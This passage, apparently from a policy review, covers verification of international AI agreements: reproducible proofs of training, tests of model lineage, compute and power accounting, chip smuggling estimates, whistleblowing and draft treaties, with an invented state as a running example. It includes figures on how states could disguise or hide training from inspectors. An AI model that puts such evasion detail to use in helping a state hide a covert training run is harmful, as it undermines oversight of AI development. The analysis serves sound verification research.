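Srivastava and colleagues removed the differences by training at higher precision than the final model needed, rounding at intervals, and recording which way the trainer rounded in close cases. Three types of Nvidia chip then produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The verifier still has to repeat the whole run, but exact repetition then lets the verifier and the trainer compare hashes and find where they first disagree by halving the interval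 each time. This takes at most eight comparisons for 200 checkpoints.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how well sampling works. If a trainer never carried out a share s of the run's segments, and the verifier repeats k segments at random, the chance of catching the fabrication is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

With ten segments, the formula gives a 65% chance of detection when 10% of the run is fabricated, 97% when 30% is, and 99.9% when half is. In the experiments, 31–47% of runs with 10% fabrication went undetected, depending on the type of model, compared with 2–4% of runs with 30% fabrication and none with 50%. The formula holds only if the verifier chooses the segments after the trainer has committed to the whole run and the trainer cannot predict the choice.

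The number of segments the verifier must repeat depends on the share of the run that was fabricated, not on the run's length. To have a 95% chance of catching a trainer who fabricated 10% of the run, the verifier must repeat 29 segments. If each segment is 50 steps and the run is a million steps, that is about 0.15% of the training, or roughly $145,000 of a $100 million run. Small changes are much harder to catch. The verifier would need 299 segments to have the same chance of catching 1% fabrication, and in SciCheck's own tests a single altered segment would have escaped at least 88% of the time.

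Verifying a model with SciCheck took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining it. Repeating the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds, but the verifier also trained a reference model to learn what honest training looks like. This reference run set the tolerance for rounding differences but otherwise added little to accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues leave to later work a check that the segments form a single run ending at the submitted model. An AI assessor would need this check to tie the submitted model to the run.

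*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Its software computes a compact fingerprint of the weights after every update, links the fingerprints in a chain of hashes, and repeats about 1% of updates during training. It detected nearly all substitutions of training data large enough to plant harmful behavior in a model, and it detected added data far more reliably than the 2023 statistical check. The trainer does most of the computation, so a verifier with little computing power can still check the record.

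| Study | Largest model | Work repeated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | The whole run | At least one retraining |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5 million | Ten short segments, plus a reference run | 1.5 to 2.3 retrainings |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | About 1% of updates | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory for the trainer |

The 2-billion figure comes from timing tests, in which Liu and Sharma trained the larger models briefly on two chips. They tested whether the software detects altered weights on a model with 100 million parameters. By comparison, Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama model on 16,384 chips. The software also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot tamper with that program. A rival government would be unlikely to accept that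 assumption, though it may be reasonable for academics competing on a leaderboard.

### Keeping the training method secret

A verifier who repeats part of a run sees the developer's code and data, which rival states would be reluctant to show each other's inspectors. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client can give the same job to several providers and get the right result if at least one is honest. The parties would then not have to agree on a single trusted verifier, but more people would see the code and data.

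A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem because it lets a verifier check that a calculation was correct without seeing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof for fine-tuning, which keeps the training examples hidden. The proof almost certainly fails if the developer swaps in forbidden data, skips an update or changes a setting. An assessor could use such a proof to confirm that a declared chat assistant came from a declared base model through the declared fine-tuning process.

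*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind of proof that takes less computation and shows only that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. The amount of computation does not depend on how long the model was trained. But a proven low score is weak evidence that the model could not do better.

Proofs of training are slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs to an image model, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite another that took about 250 seconds to prove one step of light fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model. A frontier run has millions of much larger steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute to Baker and colleagues an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

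Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could reduce the trainer's overhead to 2–10%. The developer would commit to its data, code and starting weights before training, and to samples of the intermediate results during training. Devices on the network cables would record hashes of the traffic between machines, and the developer would have to prove only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation.

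These estimates are for a system that has not been built. The largest part of the overhead comes from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable, which added 1.6–8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips. The paper lists thirteen unsolved problems and estimates that a working demonstration would take about three years. It also says that no technical check on developers' claims about training exists today.

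The design covers pretraining of conventional models, but not reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word. Even if the design worked, it could confirm how the state pretrained lineage B but miss the later training that raised B's score from 41% to 62%.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

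A hidden model is most likely to be an undeclared derivative of a declared base model, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining and leaves fewer traces. If the state declared B, the defence ministry's C would be such a model. B's transcript could be perfect and still contain no record of what the ministry did with a copy of B. Testing whether C descends from B can help if the assessor obtains some access to C.

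Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so related models keep similarities that separately trained ones lack. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) removes the structure that all models of a given design share and compares the rest. On small benchmarks that included GPT-2, a 2019 language model, every related pair scored higher for similarity than every unrelated pair. The related models had been fine-tuned, compressed or stripped of some weights. The method also correctly sorted ten public Llama 2 checkpoints into three related and seven unrelated ones.

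The test classes distilled models as unrelated to the models they were distilled from. This is correct for weights, because a distilled model starts from its own weights. But if an agreement counted distilled models as part of a lineage, assessors could not rely on this test to find them.

The assessor may not need the whole model file. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. The paper also reports that over 60% of the models on the Hugging Face Hub have no parent model listed.

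Other tests need only a model's outputs. One by Nikolic and colleagues (2025), which *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) summarises, checks whether a model's next-word predictions are closer to those of its suspected parent than to those of unrelated models. It can show that two models are related but not which came first. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the order of the base model's training data. The assessor would need that order from the developer, though part of it might be enough, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test also requires either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

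False positives would matter in a wide search. Suppose an assessor screens 1,000 models, of which 5 descend from B, with a test that detects 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 15 models, and only a third would be real descendants. The assessor should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to ask for training records, not as proof of a violation.

None of these tests can find C if the defence ministry keeps it on a closed network. They become useful if a contractor sells a product built on C, an employee leaks part of the weights, or inspectors come across an unexplained model.

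An assessor can also use these tests on the models a state has declared. If the state says it made its new public assistant by fine-tuning A, but a reliable test finds no relation between the two, the declaration is wrong. The assistant must have started from other weights, and the assessor can ask which training run produced them.

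## Estimates of finding undeclared training runs and clusters

Tests on a model's weights or outputs cannot find a model that no outsider has seen. To find the invented state's lineage B, an assessor would have to look for the chips, electricity, buildings and people that training requires. No inspectorate has yet searched for a hidden AI cluster, so nobody knows how often a search would succeed. Researchers instead use a few measurements and a larger number of modelled estimates and guesses.

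### Four tasks and six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verifying an AI agreement into four tasks. Inspectors would confirm that declared work on AI chips happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that nobody was running an unknown cluster. Success at all four would rule out a large violation, because undeclared work has to run on either a known cluster or an unknown one.

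A regime is only about as strong as its weakest check, because that is where a state would cheat. It might also cheat a little in two places and keep each violation below the size inspectors look for. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a margin, such as setting each task's threshold at half the overall limit.

The plan covers work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. It relies on six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle serve for all four tasks.

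| Layer | What inspectors would use | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Early versions, probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Some components, but no complete system |
| Physical sensors | Power draw and similar readings, together with repeats of declared work | Meters, with analysis still at the research stage |
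| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Programs in finance and other industries |
| Interviews | Admissions and inconsistent answers | Long use in nuclear and chemical inspections |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Active agencies of unknown effectiveness |

Built-in chip features would give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip had computed, but researchers keep finding ways around them. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

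Separate devices avoid that problem because inspectors could add them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would record hashes of all traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and check that data in a secure facility. A developer might still train an undeclared model inside the data centre, but would have trouble getting it out unnoticed. Cankaya's *Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps for Verifying AI Datacenter Use* notes that suppliers already sell fibre splitters in volume and that automated stock trading uses fast network taps. It remains unclear what hidden work taps in different places would still allow.

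Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of those answers are designs that nobody has built or tried to defeat. The researchers expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers of verification until much more research is done, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on people.

### Accounting for the time of known chips

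Compute accounting applies to clusters that inspectors already know about. Suppose a declared cluster has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so they achieve only a fraction of their peak speed, called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the cluster's output over 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

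The developer's declared runs account for 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The remaining 0.9 × 10²⁵ is just under the 10²⁵ threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. However, the 40% is only the inspector's assumption.

| Utilisation | Work done | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.33 × 10²⁵ | 0.13 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 3.11 × 10²⁵ | 0.91 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 3.89 × 10²⁵ | 1.69 × 10²⁵ |

If utilisation was 30%, failed jobs and small experiments might account for the gap. If it was 50%, the developer could have trained an undeclared model with almost as much compute as everything it declared. A developer could also explain the whole gap by saying that utilisation was unusually low that quarter, at only 28%. Each percentage point of utilisation represents about 7.8 × 10²³ operations, so to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, an inspector would have to know utilisation to within about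 1.3 points.

Power readings could in principle narrow the range, because every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold across kinds of work, and twofold even within a single number format. The same power reading is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computation.

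Kimpson and colleagues report the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out, as a percentage of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. The worst case is 116%, which can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. A real machine may be unable to reach this upper bound, but they also constructed a schedule that hides at least 41%. With the strictest set of extra checks, which include repeating the declared work under observed conditions, the bound falls to 5.9%.

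If these percentages held for the invented cluster, a power meter alone could miss at least 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than all the declared runs combined. With the extra checks, the limit would be 4.6 × 10²⁴, or about half of the unexplained amount at 40% utilisation. The percentages are based on laboratory measurements of an older chip, and results in a real data centre could be better or worse.

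A power meter may be much better at showing what kind of work a facility is doing. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, typically about once a second, which makes the facility's power draw rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be only answering users' requests. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

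They then tried eight disguises. The most effective hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training experiments, that disguise also required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. Inspectors who ran the daily test at 500 sites would get about one false alarm every two days, which seems manageable.

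This is the most encouraging technical result so far on undeclared training, although the power data are synthetic. The method detects a regular cycle in power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger it. It also helps only at sites that should not be training anything. The hypothetical cluster declares several training runs, so an inspector would learn nothing new from a meter that detected training there.

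### How many chips could escape

Figures on unmonitored chips differ in what they measure as well as in size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts by the research group Epoch AI to examine how much hardware could be hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) models the smuggling of American chips into China. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has guessed how many chips would escape monitoring under the institute's draft agreement. The last three figures below are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

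| Figure | What it describes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 15.7 of 20.2 million | Frontier AI chips traced to an owner | Count from public sources |
| 15% of the 20.2 million | Chips in data centres that Epoch AI located | Count from public sources |
| Nearly 300,000 | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | Tally of allegations |
| 290,000 to 1.6 million | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | Model, 90% interval |
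| 10,000 to 500,000 | Chips that would escape monitoring under an agreement | Guess |

Even the low end of the guess is a lot of hardware. This calculation of what it could train in a year at 40% utilisation is the present author's, not the researcher's:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A training run on the 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in three days but take about eight years to reach the highest. With 500,000 chips, a state could reach the highest limit in two months.

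The guess is also optimistic about the inspectors. If each of the world's 20.2 million chips counts as roughly one H100, inspectors would have to account for 97.5% of them to leave only 500,000 hidden, and for 99.95% to leave only 10,000. The researcher expects governments to accept very invasive inspections because they would see superhuman AI as a threat to everyone's survival. Less frightened governments would probably accept only less invasive inspections, which would find fewer chips.

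Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit may be too low, since knowing which company owns a chip does not reveal where it is or whether a government has borrowed it.

The American effort to keep advanced chips out of China is the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. It combined two estimates. For the first, it counted the chips named in indictments and news reports and assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of what smugglers diverted, a share based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.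 Two cases account for almost 90% of those named chips, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles.

The two results, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, though both draw on some of the same reporting. The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If the 300,000 chips in the known cases all reached China, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%. Epoch AI considers any rate in that range plausible.

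Documents alone reveal only a small part of the smuggling trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Prosecutors value the servers in the largest smuggling case at $2.5 billion. C4ADS was tracing routes, not estimating the total, but the gap suggests that an inspectorate relying on customs records would miss most of what it was looking for.

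Smuggling is an imperfect guide to what would happen under an agreement. The United States had no inspectors in China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. Parties to an agreement would open their data centres and help to trace sales. Many smuggled chips may also not be hidden, but sitting in data centres that China would declare. But smugglers are private traders who have to advertise for customers, which a government hiding chips for its own use would not need to do.

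### Following new chips from the factory

New chips should be much easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Three firms make the high-speed memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of sites could record almost every new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues propose checking a random sample of chips at intervals until their owners destroy them.

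If this worked, a state could hide only the chips it had before the agreement began, and that stock would shrink as the chips wore out. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible and will remain so for some years. They do not examine how each side would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which matters because China is building its own chip industry. Inspectors would need the same access to Chinese factories as to TSMC's.

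### Looking for unknown data centres

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres above this size if nobody has tried to hide them. Big cooling towers are unusual on a building with only 2,000 square metres of floor space, though they are common on very large buildings. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre container.

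The 10-megawatt figure relies on one test of software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This test is limited evidence. Intelligence agencies with better images may do better, but deliberate concealment would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

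Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility company would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. A load of 0.1 megawatts would resemble those of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more hopeful about such data, especially when several sources are combined. They suggest infrared images, which could show a building's waste heat, and bank reports of unusual purchases. They also note that economists have used electricity consumption to question China's official growth figures. That precedent is a little weaker than it sounds, because national electricity consumption can reveal an exaggerated growth rate without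 helping anyone find a particular building.

More efficient chips will make all these searches harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues for five years, a cluster as powerful as 10,000 H100s will need only about 1 megawatt, well below the size that Clymer's software could recognise. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. Another is that a hidden cluster may not need a new building, since roughly 500 existing data centres have more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

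### Training across many sites

Developers prefer to train on one large cluster because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but they can also divide the work among smaller sites connected over the internet. MIRI's draft agreement would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that, under the original wording, a state could avoid registration by linking many sites that were each too small to require it.

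The institute simulated such a network, extrapolating from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. In the simulation, adding a limit on each site's memory to the registration rule nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many sites. MIRI argues that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that a state could not be sure every technician would keep quiet.

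That argument is persuasive for frontier-scale training, but a smaller project would leave fewer traces. At 16 chips per site, the 10,000 chips in the low guess would fill only 625 sites. A state willing to break the registration rule could use fewer, larger sites. Baker and colleagues expect physical searches to have difficulty finding dispersed training. They have more confidence in tracking chips from the factory and in learning about the training from people who would have to know about it.

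### People who would know

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in the papers on three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The counts probably leave out many others, such as the builders and maintenance staff of data centres. If each of n people who knew about a secret project had an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be

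1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254 | Almost 100% | 71% |

The team sizes are real, but the 1% and 0.1% are invented, and nobody has good data on the true rate. People's decisions about reporting also aren't independent. A government that vets and watches its staff lowers everyone's chance of reporting at once, and a project inside a defence ministry would recruit people who believed in it. Iraq's nuclear program had a large staff, yet inspectors learned how big the program was only after the 1991 war.

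Rewards and regular contact with inspectors could raise the rate of whistleblowing. Wasil and colleagues recount that three whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the American bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million in awards. A citizen of a rival state would have more trouble collecting such a reward and might face prison for trying. The state could also prevent its staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors interview employees in person at regular intervals. Each employee could speak privately, and a request for an interview would not mark anyone as an informer.

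Interviews can also expose people who intend to lie, because a large group has trouble keeping a false story consistent. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list to protect commercial and military secrets. They note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable but decline to recommend developing them, since governments could abuse the technology.

Intelligence agencies can look for informants without the other state's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since both would have strong reasons to do so, but their evidence would be hard for anyone else to check.

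Automation could weaken all of these methods. As AI agents do more of the engineering, a secret project may need fewer engineers than GPT-4 did. It would still need people to run the data centre and direct the work. But if the number of people who knew about the project fell from 287 to 50, the chance of a report would drop from 94% to 39%, even at the higher rate in the table.

### Why a small run can matter

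Accounting for chips is useful only to the extent that dangerous abilities require a lot of computation, and that link is strongest for pretraining. But in the running example, fine-tuning alone took B past the trigger. If the pretraining took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the fine-tuning 1% as much, the hypothetical 10,000-chip cluster could do the fine-tuning in under a day. The 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations that the inspector could not explain would be enough for 30 such runs.

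MIRI's draft agreement addresses this with a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for training that starts from an existing model. The same cluster could perform that many operations in seven hours. No power meter or estimate of utilisation is nearly precise enough to reveal seven missing hours in 90 days.

Distillation weakens the link further, because a developer can learn from a model that someone else paid to train. In written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Mahmood reported OpenAI's accusation that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had used American models' answers to build near-frontier models without costly innovation. OpenAI competes with the companies it accuses, and the testimony does not establish how much they gained. But the computation used to build the original models would not appear in a Chinese data centre's records.

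Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If the requirement halves every year and a model that reaches the trigger takes 10²⁶ operations today, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to train it now but only 36 days in three years. An agreement with a fixed limit would therefore protect less each year, while a falling limit would require inspectors to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones does.

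Baker and colleagues accept that no regime could hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way for governments to learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before the same abilities spread to smaller developers. On that view, missing a small run is tolerable if it only reproduces what declared models could do a year or two earlier. The argument is weaker when the small run starts from the strongest existing model, as the defence ministry's version of B does. The argument also assumes that inspectors know about B.

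Tracking chips, which Scher and Thiergart prefer, doesn't solve this problem, because a small run can use chips that inspectors have already counted. Cankaya similarly expects that checking only totals, such as the computation used to train a model, would not be enough. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips, or network taps, might eventually show this even for small runs. The methods inspectors could use now depend on people telling them about a run, and a small run needs few people.

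## Proposed AI agreements: who selects the systems and what happens to gaps

Several researchers have designed agreements that would limit a state's control over what an assessor sees, but no government has adopted one. AI companies have voluntarily tried a few of the proposed rules. The rest are supported only by reasoning and by analogy with arms control.

### What states would declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty, written for MIRI. The United States and China would lead the regime, and an inspectorate answerable to both would run it. Within 120 days, each party would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, listing the chips' locations, serial numbers and connections, and it would update the register every 90 days. Each party would also report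 any training run above 10²² operations beforehand and let inspectors review the code and data. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The inspectorate could test models from reported runs, mainly to learn whether the limits needed changing. But the draft does not require parties to list the models they already have. If the invented state had trained lineages B and C before the treaty took effect, it would have to register the chips they ran on but would not have to mention either model unless it trained one further with more than 10²² operations.

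This omission was easier to defend in 2025, because existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. That assumption is now harder to support. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, each recent generation of models has taken over more of the work of AI research. An agreement signed now would need to list existing model lineages as well as chips.

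Daley works through a narrower case, meant as an aid to thinking and not as a treaty text. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above an agreed amount of computation, and would prohibit any such run that was not declared and monitored. Declared runs could be any size, because the purpose is to warn each side of what the other is building. A joint secretariat would compare records from laboratories and cloud companies with chip inventories. A threshold set for pretraining would probably miss the fine-tuning that produced C.

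*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares five kinds of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI development. To verify compliance with regulation, states would need to check the computation inside data centres. According to the report, they could not do this today but could after five years of serious effort. States would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a shared data centre, checked by both sides, that could process sensitive records without revealing them.

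The Safe AI Forum published the newest of these studies, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November. It examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that another state can check through oversight, technical proofs or infrastructure. Shih and colleagues note that the methods differ in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both governments will need more research and testing. Starting from claims works better for checking that a declaration is correct than for checking that it is complete, because a claim to have no other model above the trigger gives inspectors nothing to examine.

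IFP proposes thresholds for automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. A finished model can do research without a new training run, so declarations under this scheme would have to cover how organisations use their models. The US-China talks have so far been less ambitious. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed notification system for incidents that threaten national security. A hidden model that caused no incident would not be reported under that system.

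| Proposal | What states declare | Who selects what to examine | Military programs | What follows an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100s, and training runs above 10²² operations | The inspectorate, which can request any checkpoint from a reported run | Covered, with lighter access at sensitive sites | More monitoring, loss of chips or sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
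| Daley | Training runs above an agreed amount of computation | A joint secretariat, within agreed limits | Left open | Graduated penalties, agreed in advance |
| Harack and colleagues | Computation in data centres | The verifying state, through devices in the other's data centres | Assumed to need covering | Depends on the agreement |

### Military sites

Under the MIRI draft, military data centres are registered like any others, but the inspectorate could use more automated equipment at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect that some armed forces and intelligence agencies will want no monitoring at all, and acknowledge that other parties may find special treatment unfair. The inspectorate would decide which sites qualify, but the United States and China, which have the largest programs, could each veto its decisions, including those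 about their own sites.

Lighter access is much better than an exemption because the assessor would know that the site exists and how many chips it has. Similarly, nuclear inspectors know the amount of submarine fuel even though they cannot inspect it.

Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces will use AI for secret purposes and that treaties may have to govern even those uses. They are fairly optimistic about verification in data centres but expect only limited verification of weapons, even after five years of work. Inspectors would therefore have their best chance of learning about C while the defence ministry was training it, because C would be hard to verify under an agreement once the ministry had installed it in a drone or a missile.

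About a third of the countries at a summit on military AI in February signed a declaration on using the technology in warfare, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a commentator named Jin, who gives defence secrecy as one reason, since it makes any rules extremely hard to verify. The refusal suggests that an agreement covering military programs will be harder to get than one that leaves them out. It does not prove that either government would reject the testing of models, because the declaration concerned the use of AI in war.

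### Taking the choice away from the declarer

A full inventory, due before any testing starts, is meant to stop a state from omitting a whole lineage. Like METR's request for each company's strongest model, it would force the invented state to disclose B or lie, and inspectors could compare the list with chip sales and electricity records. But the inventory also creates a security risk. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in registered, consolidated chips being easier to disable if a party breaks the rules, while a government that fears attack would see the same register as a list of targets, which is the problem in Coe and Vaynman's model. Inspectors also could not learn from a register of chips, however complete, which models those chips have produced.

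The MIRI draft would let inspectors ask for any checkpoint from a reported run, so a state could not choose to submit a conveniently early one. But the state would be giving its weights to a body that its main rival helps to run. One article guarantees that parties will not gain access to models they did not train, but another requires the inspectorate to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Unless the draft reconciles these articles, a developer could reasonably fear that a checkpoint sent for testing would reach the rival government.

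Periodic reviews of whole organisations would cover models that nobody plans to release. METR's pilot showed that four American companies would accept a voluntary version. The MIRI draft would go further and place American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, but to enforce a ban on certain research. Few companies would welcome a rival power's auditors. A state could also avoid the rule by moving B's team to an organisation outside the review, so the duty would have to fall on the state and cover every organisation that can train or run a frontier model. Even then, if reviews took place every six months, a lineage that appeared at a random moment would wait three months on average to be reviewed.

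Requiring notice of each new lineage or major branch would close those gaps. In the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve a reportable run in writing before it began. But the number of runs could make this difficult. A cluster of 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation performs 10²² operations in about 42 minutes, so it could complete nearly 35 runs of that size in a day. A low threshold would overwhelm inspectors with routine notices, but a high one would miss the fine-tuning that took B past the trigger. Developers could reduce the load by filing one notice for a group of similar experiments, but they would then decide which experiments were similar.

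Follow-up access on suspicion is the only one of these rules aimed at places and models missing from every list. Daley would let the joint secretariat request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation, so no single government would have to accuse another. The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections and gives the inspected country 24 hours to open the site, during which officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft does not mention data connections, through which a developer could send B's weights in the meantime.

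The MIRI draft's worse weakness is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which an accused state cannot do alone under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the draft, a government whose request failed could still act alone, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or force, and the council would review the action only afterwards. Such action is a dangerous substitute for an inspection. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. At that rate, inspectors would need at least five years to visit as many suspected sites as Syria has.

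A presumption against a party that withholds something would penalise silence. The MIRI draft contains two versions of this presumption. One treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superhuman AI, and the other requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. The second is better suited to a capability regime because nobody has to prove or even allege cheating. A state that refused to let assessors test a known model would have to stop using it. This would sometimes punish an innocent state that was protecting other secrets. It would also give a state with a secret model more reason to hide it, since disclosing it would start the process that could shut it down.

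The inventory rule should come first because it makes the other rules work better. An assessor can select systems from the inventory, compare new notices with it and treat a discrepancy as grounds for a visit.

### How much completeness to demand

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not the science of detecting explosions. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

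Daley expects bargaining over AI to be similar but more complicated. To check that a state has declared all its large runs, inspectors need data on its chips, their connections and their workloads. A rival could use the same data to estimate how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power, or when a laboratory will finish its next model. States would therefore restrict the data, which would leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement could cite that doubt to demand more access. Better analytical tools would help both inspectors and spies, so better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach.

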